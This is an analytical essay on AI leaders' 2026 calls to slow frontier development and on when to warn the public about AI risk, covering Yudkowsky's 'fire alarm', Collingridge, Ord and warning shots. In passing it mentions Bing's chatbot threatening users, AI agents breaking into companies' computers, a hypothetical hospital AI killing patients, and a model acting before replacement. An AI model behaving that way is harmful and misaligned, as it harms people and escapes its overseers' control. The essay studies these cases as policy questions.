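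Amodei also wrote that slowing down had "made little sense" in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone significantly or act coherently in the world, so he thought studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable answer about research on the models themselves, but the 2023 letter also called for time to set up regulators and independent audits. Governments could have started on those without a dangerous model to study, and three years later Amodei asked for something similar.

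Other company leaders responded within two days. Altman said he agreed and that OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* reports that Hassabis thought the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that its details still needed work. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported independent auditors but did not want a handful of companies to control the technology, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

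These men did not all mean the same thing by slowing down. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*, Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. That would not address Amodei's first concern, which is what companies do with their models internally, and it would give the public less experience of the latest AI.

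### What governments did with the message

President Trump rejected the call. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, within three days of the essay he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He also said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," which is Karnofsky's competition frame. In practice, his officials had been less consistent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain: AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported in July that fears of cyberattacks had already forced them to improvise regulation twice that summer, first for Anthropic's newest models and then for one of OpenAI's.

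The reaction in China was also hostile. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development". The newspaper had grounds for saying this, because Amodei wanted the United States to negotiate with China but also to preserve its lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Keeping China behind may make a slowdown easier for American officials to accept, but it gives Chinese officials less reason to believe that the aim is safety.

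The New Indian Express piece explains this problem with a mathematical model of a two-player race, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one situation, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Amodei fears this and wants to prevent it with chip controls. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting once it believes a catastrophe would be severe enough, and cutting its chip supply does not make it stop. The piece criticizes Amodei for writing three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing information on incidents with Beijing. If the model is right, a warning that convinces Chinese leaders of the danger could be worth more than one that reassures Washington.

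Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. Six days later, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. The companies got public support for part of Amodei's first step, and Trump could approve of oversight without accepting a slower pace. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company could endanger the public by breaking its promises, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported.

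On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, and rules that would stop a company from training or using more capable models until its safeguards improved. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The essay begins with his hopes of finding treatments for diseases that had affected his family. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that he finds such openings frustrating because Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

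Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) said the proposals had met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics thought they went too far, and others not far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the American bill to ban superintelligence: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better."

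Amodei had also written that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His company, Anthropic, had said in June that the world should have the option of a temporary pause. Anthropic could hold both positions because it had always made a pause depend on verification that does not exist yet. But a reader of both texts could reasonably wonder how much the company wants that option.

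### Whether the warnings are marketing

By June 2026 Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused it of comparing its technology to nuclear weapons and then racing ahead anyway. He said it wanted the government "to save us from... you". The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought the company was promoting itself before the share sale by discussing a pause it did not intend to make. *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*, in Outlook Business, quotes both men.

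OpenAI stopped training its latest models for a little over two weeks during the summer. According to The Indian Express, it also put its largest planned training run on hold while it added safeguards. These decisions are hard to explain as publicity, since you would expect a company whose warnings were only marketing to avoid such delays. But they do not prove unusual concern, because any business might stop work on a product that had just broken into other companies' computers, if only to avoid lawsuits.

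Altman's decision not to sell shares in OpenAI in 2026 is weaker evidence. He called a sale "ill-advised" given the concerns about safety. But *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, in International Business Times, reports that his finance chief had told staff the month before that a sale could come as early as 2027, so he may not have given up much.

Anthropic made its clearest sacrifice in November, when it postponed the first stage of training its next major model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft, and Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and planned to move more than 100 others. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, quotes him as calling the delay "very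 substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

But looking responsible did not obviously conflict with pleasing investors on the day Anthropic announced the delay. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, reports that the company's shares, which had begun trading only weeks earlier, rose about 9% that day. Other things may have moved the price, and the delay may still prove expensive if a competitor gets ahead.

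Amodei has long hoped to create what he calls a race to the top, in which responsible behaviour helps a company attract staff and customers, so its competitors copy it. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. If this works, good conduct also serves partly as marketing, as he intends. A warning can therefore be both sincere and profitable, so proof that Anthropic benefits from its reputation would not show that its leaders are lying.

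Some of the companies' actions are also hard to reconcile with their warnings. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI supports slowing development when necessary, but one of its three main goals is to build an automated AI researcher. It thinks AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. OpenAI says it will need such systems to make enough progress on alignment, but they would also drive the acceleration it warns about.

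Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is only 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of what Amodei wants Congress to require, and it exempts safety work. Musk has given up even less. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that he endorsed the call for a slower pace but sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic, and that his own AI company raised $20 billion to expand.

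The companies cite competition to explain the gap between their words and their actions. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but one that slows alone falls behind without making the others safer. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company acts sensibly and all end up worse off. The problem is real, but it is also a convenient excuse, because every company can use it as long as the others don't slow down. Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company has at least some room to slow down by itself.

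Mowshowitz, who has criticised Anthropic in detail, thinks it sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. He says that at other times circumstances dictate what it does in ways outsiders cannot easily see. His view fits the evidence better than the theory that the warnings are all advertising. Coxon's case also counts against that theory, since he resigned and accused the industry, including his own employer, of putting competition before safety.

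### Whether the rules would favour the companies

The critics' strongest argument holds even if the executives are sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition between unregulated AI companies is dangerous and grants that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objects that Amodei's company should not set the pace because it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A sincere executive may still conclude that the safest rules are the ones his company can accept. This also answers Trump's question about an industry that wants to bankrupt itself, since the leading companies could expect to survive the rules they proposed.

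The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that such rules would strangle new companies, which cannot afford the lawyers and audits. Amodei had answered a similar charge in August. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that disadvantage the leading AI companies. He thought critics in Silicon Valley assumed that regulation always protects big business, while people elsewhere saw it as a way to restrain corporate power. In his view, whether regulation protects or restrains big companies depends on the rule.

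His own proposals point in both directions. One would restrict distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers.

| Proposal | How it might help Anthropic | How it might cost Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and independent testing | A large company can afford them more easily than a new competitor | Testers could block one of its models |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before new models help build their successors | A challenger about to take the lead would have to wait | Anthropic would have to wait each time it advanced the frontier |
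| Relief from competition law so that companies can agree on a pace | Competitors could agree to compete less | It would have to keep to the agreed pace |
| Chip controls and action against distillation | Chinese companies and makers of cheaper models would find it harder to catch up | It could sell less in the affected markets |
| A federal minimum that states can exceed, with companies still liable for harm | Little obvious benefit | It would face stricter state laws and lawsuits |

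The last proposal is the strongest evidence against the charge. Amodei asked for neither a national law that overrode the states nor protection from lawsuits for those who complied with it, though a company that wanted favourable rules would normally ask for both. The proposals on competition law, chips and distillation give the critics stronger grounds. But Altman said companies could begin without waiting for relief from competition law, which suggests that they could do a good deal without the measure that looks most like a cartel.

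Outside evaluators would help only if they were independent of the AI companies. The American Conservative says that METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed outside testers to carry out the mandatory tests. A government agency would depend less on the companies, but a licensed tester that relied on their fees would have a reason to be lenient.

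## The arguments for speaking early and for waiting

Before 2026, Amodei was among those who thought strong regulatory measures should wait. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a forum post, quotes his earlier statement that they would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" than existed at the time. Anyone who wants to alarm the public must also choose whether to wait for stronger evidence, so two people can agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether to say so now.

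### Four reasons to speak early

The case for speaking early rests on four premises:

1. Institutions need years to act.
2. The first messages people hear affect how they interpret later ones.
3. People have a right to a say in so large a change, and they cannot use it if nobody has told them about the change.
4. No event will tell everyone at once that the time has come.

The cases mostly support the first premise. The pause letter asked for new regulators and independent audits in March 2023, and Amodei was still asking Congress for mandatory tests in November 2026. However, governments can move faster after a shock. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957. By 1959 the American government had tripled the annual budget of its National Science Foundation, although Americans had known about Soviet science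 for years. But giving an existing agency more money is much easier than negotiating a treaty with a rival, so a shock may not save advocates of a treaty much time.

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. People with different values disagreed more about nanotechnology after reading the same two paragraphs about it. But 20 years after Drexler wrote about grey goo, most Americans had heard nothing about nanotechnology. First messages seem to have mattered more among the few people who could act on them. Altman and Musk decided in 2015 that someone better than Google should build AI first, and AI companies still cite competition as a reason not to slow down alone.

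The right to a say in transformative AI does not depend on whether publicity works. Yudkowsky's timetable of 2000 put the general public last, and someone who believes in this right should object to that even if the plan would have succeeded. People need to hear about the change while they can still affect it, which might mean by 2035 if transformative AI arrives in 2050, but the right does not require telling them any earlier. Since nobody knows the arrival date, anyone who waits risks telling them too late. People also need an accurate account, because an exaggerated one would not put them in a good position to decide either.

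### No fire alarm

The fourth premise comes from Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which MIRI announced to its supporters in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

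Yudkowsky argued that smoke from under a door is better evidence of fire than a fire alarm, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that there would be many signs that transformative AI was coming but none that worked like an alarm, because people would always be able to dispute what each sign meant.

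In his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed with people who thought it was too early to work on AI safety. He used an example from Stuart Russell: if astronomers saw an alien ship that would land in 30 years, people would start preparing at once. He also argued that people can't count on experts to tell them when a technology is close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised the first sustained chain reaction. If the people closest to a discovery can be this wrong, outsiders have little chance of seeing it coming. Researchers also tend to judge the future by how hard their work is with today's tools, but five years later a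 student may be able to do the same work in a week.

Yudkowsky suspected that most confident forecasts had no real reasoning behind them. At one conference, after several famous researchers agreed that general AI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. One said AI would not reach 80–90% on a test of common sense in reading, where it then scored 50–60%. Within months a program scored up to 70%. The prediction still held, but it looked less safe.

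So far, nobody has found a sign that general AI is near that everyone accepts. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists several that people once proposed, including victory at chess and Go and passing the Turing test. AI has since achieved them without convincing most people that general AI was imminent. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni proposed a set of warning signs called "canaries". A critic in the forum discussion *New article from Oren Etzioni* objected that they would help only if they appeared long enough before general AI arrived.

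Yudkowsky was less accurate about how prominent people would behave. He expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep dismissing the danger until general AI had almost arrived, but in 2026 several asked for a slowdown. He had allowed that the signs might become blatant shortly before it arrived, so their requests may mean either that he was wrong or that general AI is close. The agreement he thought impossible still does not exist. Forecasts differ by two decades, and the American president has called fear of AI a hoax.

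The argument was about when to start research, which people can do without anyone else's approval. Publicity differs because it can make people less afraid of looking foolish. The 2023 extinction statement showed worried researchers that others were worried too, which is much of what an alarm does. One reader of the essay added that people leave a building when the alarm rings partly because they practiced doing so in school. Advocates may therefore be able to create part of an alarm and train people to respond to it, but both take time.

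Another of Yudkowsky's arguments, the "law of continued failure", counts against both waiting and speaking early. He argues that a society foolish enough to ignore aliens due in 30 years will not suddenly behave sensibly when it gets an uncertain sign that they are due in five. If so, waiting for a sign is pointless, but officials who cannot respond to strong evidence may not respond to early speeches either.

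He also noticed that people who planned to donate to his institute "next year" were often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. He suggested that anyone who meant to work on AI safety later spend a couple of hours every six months on the best plan they could devise, and publish it. Advocates who prefer to wait could similarly write down which event they are waiting for and what they will say when it happens.

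### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a more general problem with timing. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as saying that people can control a technology in its early stages but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". In 1908, for example, it was still easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could predict the air pollution. When the pollution became obvious, whole cities already depended on cars.

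The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with about 40 years of environmental and safety regulation, and finds it real but not hopeless. A new technology often does harm in a familiar way. For example, regulators already know what factory smoke does to people's lungs, even if the factory uses a new process. They have also managed civil aviation well, because a limited number of competent organisations run it and engineers can build in several layers of protection. They have struggled more when the cause of harm is new, when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is hard to define.

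Acting early on transformative AI is difficult because there is no precedent for losing control of a machine more intelligent than people, and legislators cannot agree on what superintelligence is. It helps that, as in aviation, only a few companies are involved, since few can afford the data centres for the most advanced systems. That may change as computing gets cheaper, which is a reason to act before it does.

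The second half of the dilemma applies well to publicity. In May 2015 OpenAI was an idea in an email, and one sceptical reply might have stopped it. By 2026 the leading AI companies were worth around a trillion dollars each, and their investors had good reason to resist a halt. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes Collingridge as saying that change by that stage has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

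The first half of Collingridge's dilemma also applies to speakers, who have the most freedom to choose a message when they know least about the subject. In 2000 Yudkowsky urged readers to help build the technology he now wants to stop, and Drexler took 18 years to publish a correction about grey goo. Unlike with cars, early talk about AI seems to have influenced who built the technology and may have sped up its development, which Collingridge's dilemma takes for granted.

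Collingridge recommended decisions that people can correct later, and Genus and Stirling list keeping options open among his other remedies. A speaker who follows this advice would avoid messages that are embarrassing to revise. MIRI's request for an "off-switch" holds up well whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2048, unlike a poster saying that AI will kill everyone by 2030.

### Ord's analysis of early and late work

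In 2014 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked when people should work on a risk that may be decades away. He thought early work is often poorly targeted. A researcher might spend ten years making one kind of AI safe, then learn that a different kind mattered, or that others would have solved the problem anyway. Ord called this nearsightedness. It favours waiting, but he found four considerations that favour starting early. He was mainly discussing research and careers, but the last column of the table applies his categories to publicity.

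| Consideration | Better early or late? | Equivalent in publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness: distant problems are hard to see clearly | Late | A campaign for a detailed law may target the wrong technology |
| Course setting: correcting a wrong direction | Early | Testing a message before millions of people hear it |
| Self-improvement: lasting gains in skill or influence | Early | Earning a reputation for accuracy |
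| Growth: work that brings in more workers or money | Early | Recruiting supporters |
| Serial depth: stages that must follow one another | Early | Informing advisers, who then inform ministers, who then negotiate |

Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much as the same work done later. An hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of later work. These were informed guesses, and he called for better models. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He recommended that people spend the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth.

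MIRI did almost the opposite, concentrating on research from 2013 and turning to the public only after the results disappointed it. Those results are what you would expect if Ord was right about nearsightedness, but the research may have failed because the problem is very hard at any time. Ord also recognised that some early research is useful because it gives a subject academic credibility, and that credibility may have helped the experts who spoke up after 2014.

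The part of his analysis about recruitment applies best to publicity. He warned that a movement which grows too fast may change its values or collapse, but he did not consider that recruits may end up working against the movement's aims. A hundred extra hours of work help only if people spend them reducing the risk, and some people who became convinced that AI would be powerful spent theirs building it.

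Ord later added an argument from his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt, who concluded in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that, other things being equal, people should prefer earlier work and work on risks that may come early. Nobody knows when AI will become dangerous. If it becomes dangerous in 2027, almost no one but the people campaigning in 2026 will have had the chance to campaign beforehand. If it becomes dangerous in 2050, thousands more may join them, and each campaigner will matter less. Advocates should therefore give more weight to early dates than the forecasts alone suggest. This argument applies to publicity as directly as to research.

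### Four reasons to wait

People who prefer to wait argue that vague warnings cannot guide action, that attention fades, that the topic may become partisan, and that failed predictions reduce trust.

Vagueness is a better reason to delay a campaign for a law than to delay talking to scientists and funders. Officials cannot draft a law from a one-sentence warning about extinction, and no scientific field disbanded in response to Bill Joy's appeal. But a vague message can be enough for people who are able to work out the details themselves. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter was mild and general, yet researchers found enough work to do with the money Elon Musk donated.

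Attention fades after each burst of news, as it did in the months after the pause letter. Yet the share of Americans who name AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction has kept rising in the Existential Risk Observatory's small surveys. An advocate who waits to run one large campaign risks having it forgotten within a year, whereas repeated early messages may add up.

The worry about partisanship comes largely from climate change. According to *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a 2023 forum post, about half of the American public grew more sceptical as the evidence became stronger and experts agreed more. The post noted that opinions about AI did not yet follow party lines, and urged advocates to persuade people while that was still true.

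By October 2026, a partisan gap had appeared. In a poll reported by the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The parties were closer on other questions. About 8 in 10 adults, including most people in both parties, considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few thought either party would handle AI better.

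Campaigners probably would not have prevented the gap by staying silent. Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain from it, and he could have taken that position whatever campaigners did. Kahan's experiment with fictional experts suggests that finding speakers whom both parties trust matters more than when advocates speak.

### The fear of crying wolf

In 2023, a writer who shared the concern about existential risk gave the fourth reason for waiting its clearest statement, in a note of caution about the recent wave of news coverage. The writer thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, but the public was hearing that it was close. If the writer was right, people in 2028 would have seen AI's benefits and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe. They would remember the 2023 warnings as an embarrassment, just when the risk was becoming acute and leaders'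 support mattered most.

The writer did not think raising the alarm had been wrong, and accepted that so much early publicity might prove necessary. The writer advised advocates to say clearly that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and that it could well be more than ten years away. The writer also advised them not to gloat about winning the argument, since they might lose it again within five years, and to cooperate with critics of AI's present harms, who might look like the ones who had been right.

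One reader replied that even if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years away, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, so few people would think the warnings had been silly. The writer called this a strong counterargument. Another reader disagreed, arguing that impressive and apparently harmless AI would make it easier to claim that "doomers" had slowed down something wonderful.

For a while, events seemed to justify the fear. In late 2025 *MIT Technology Review* included interviews with people worried about AI in a series about correcting hype. The article began, "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer," as quoted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. A summary of the article, *The AI doomers feel undeterred* (2025), mentions the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 as a setback for them. That year the post *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed that people who feared AI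 seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 felt basically like 2025.

The backlash had not arrived by late 2026. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a September Politico poll in which most Americans believed AI could destroy humanity. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) mainly found that people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In that October poll, 64% said development was too fast and only 8% said it was too slow.

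These polls do not refute the note, which was about what would happen if AI disappointed people, and so far it has not. AI improved quickly, and OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July 2026, three years after the warnings that might have looked foolish. The note's fear may still be tested, because advocates are again giving dates, some as early as 2027, to a much larger audience than the one that saw Yudkowsky miss his date of 2010. Gary Marcus, who doubts that current methods will lead to general AI, warns in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people may ignore the alarm when true general AI arrives.

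### Preparing now and speaking loudest after a scare

Some advocates hope to avoid both mistakes by preparing now and making their main appeal after a "warning shot", an event that frightens people without destroying them. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* recommended this after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023. The post observed that some sceptics, including Marcus, had become more worried since then, and that few people concerned about AI safety were ready to speak to the public about it.

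People disagree about what a frightening event means. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, by definition, so one person sees a narrow escape where another sees a bug already fixed. Many people, for example, found Sydney's threats funny.

Even deaths caused by AI might not convince people of the danger. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes a hypothetical case in which an AI running hospital equipment kills several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a grieving family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest. The essay concludes that a disaster works as a warning only for people who have already learned what it would mean. Soares (2022), in *Warning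 shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, notes that COVID-19 did not lead governments to prepare adequately for a worse pandemic.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, published in summer 2026, sets out eight conditions an event would have to meet to produce effective action.

| Condition | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| It is likely to happen | Defenders with early access to powerful AI might prevent an attack on a power grid |
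| It happens in time | A severe pandemic could occupy governments while AI development continued |
| People feel it | Power cuts from cyberattacks in Ukraine lasted only hours, and few people outside the security field remember them |
| It is sudden | Armed robots have appeared in war step by step, so people have got used to them |
| It is unexpected | Films and experts have predicted cyberattacks for years |
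| People attribute it to AI | Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and AI's part in a pandemic would be harder to trace |
| It turns people against AI development | An army that sees AI win battles will want more of it |
| A suitable response is ready | Governments may choose whatever policy looks easiest |

The break-ins of July 2026 met several of these conditions, and two readers of *Preparing for a warning shot* recognised them as the kind of event it had described. By September, two legislatures were considering campaigners' bills to ban superintelligence. But by December the main result in the United States was a voluntary accord, so the break-ins had made officials more willing to listen but had not led them to do what the campaigners wanted.

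The most serious objection to waiting is that a convincing event may come too late. A contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* points out that an AI capable of a truly alarming act might already have caused a catastrophe in some other way. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any earlier disaster would have to come from a much weaker AI. Companies could then claim they needed to build a better one quickly for defence.

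*Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful. It notes that companies replace their models often, so a model that expects to be replaced may act before it is strong enough to succeed. Models are also very good at some things and poor at others, which makes partial failures more likely. A reader of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argued that accidents are also useful because engineers can study them, as investigators study plane crashes.

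Preparation is worthwhile on either view, since a drafted law and a trained spokesperson are useful even if no scare ever comes. Staying quiet in the meantime is harder to defend, because if people have to understand the danger before an event can frighten them in the right way, much of the preparation is telling them about it now.

### An illustrative threshold

A simple model shows how these considerations trade off. The numbers are invented. Let p be the chance that transformative AI arrives within some period, such as the next 15 years. Let g be the amount by which speaking now raises the chance that society is ready for it, and B the value of being ready. Let C be the credibility cost, the trust that speakers lose if the period ends and nothing has happened. Speaking now pays if

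p × g × B > (1 − p) × C

The left side is the expected benefit, which speakers get only if AI arrives. The right side is the expected cost, which they pay only if it does not. Rearranging gives the threshold that p has to exceed:

p > C ÷ (g × B + C)

Suppose speaking raises the chance of being ready by five percentage points (g = 0.05) and being ready is worth 100 units (B = 100). Then g × B is 5. If the loss of credibility is 1 unit, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or one in six. If it is 5 units, the threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 5), or one half.

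The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI will have had an effect comparable in scale to agriculture's by 2040. At that probability, the expected benefit of speaking early is 1.75. The expected harm is 0.65 if C, the harm from a missed prediction, is 1, but it rises to 3.25 if C is 5, which makes speaking early a net loss. Two advocates can therefore accept the same forecast and disagree about whether to speak because one expects a missed prediction to do more damage.

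Speakers have some control over C. They lose less trust when a given year passes uneventfully if they said the date was uncertain. Giving an early date may not even increase g, since nearer dates did not generally make people more worried in Menon and Zhang's experiment.

B and g are much harder to estimate. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post from 2026, cites a tentative estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that the risk of an AI takeover is about 45% in one scenario and about 7% in another, mostly because the second has more political will. He has since lowered his estimate of the effect. If being ready reduces the risk by the original 38 percentage points, a g of 0.05 reduces it by 1.9 points. That would be a large benefit for a publicity campaign, but nobody has measured whether any campaign has achieved it.

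The model compares speaking now with saying nothing, but an advocate can also wait for a frightening event. Suppose speaking after one would raise readiness by 10 points instead of five, with no loss of credibility. With p at 35% and C at 1, speaking now is worth 1.75 − 0.65 = 1.1 units. Waiting is worth 3.5 units multiplied by the chance that the event comes in time, so waiting is better if that chance is above about 31%. This result depends on the audience being ready to understand the event, and waiting loses its advantage if the later message needs early speech to work.

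So far g has been positive, but it may be negative if, as Karnofsky argues, a warning can start a race. Suppose a message raises the chance of being ready by five percentage points by making some listeners more careful, but lowers it by seven by persuading others to build AI first. Then g is −0.02, and g × B is −2. The left side of the first inequality is below zero for any p above zero, while the right side is never negative, so speaking does more expected harm than good. The expected damage grows with p, because the race matters most if AI is close. At p = 0.5 and C = 1, the speaker expects to lose 1 unit through the race and another 0.5 in credibility.

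Marcus argues that something like this has already happened, with talk of imminent general AI making governments "covetous" of the technology. The public seems less eager to race, since slightly fewer than half of Americans in the October 2026 poll considered competing with China highly important. But a few officials and investors can outweigh millions of cautious voters, so g depends heavily on who is listening. If a speaker suspects that g is negative, a better forecast of p will not help, and they need a different message or audience.
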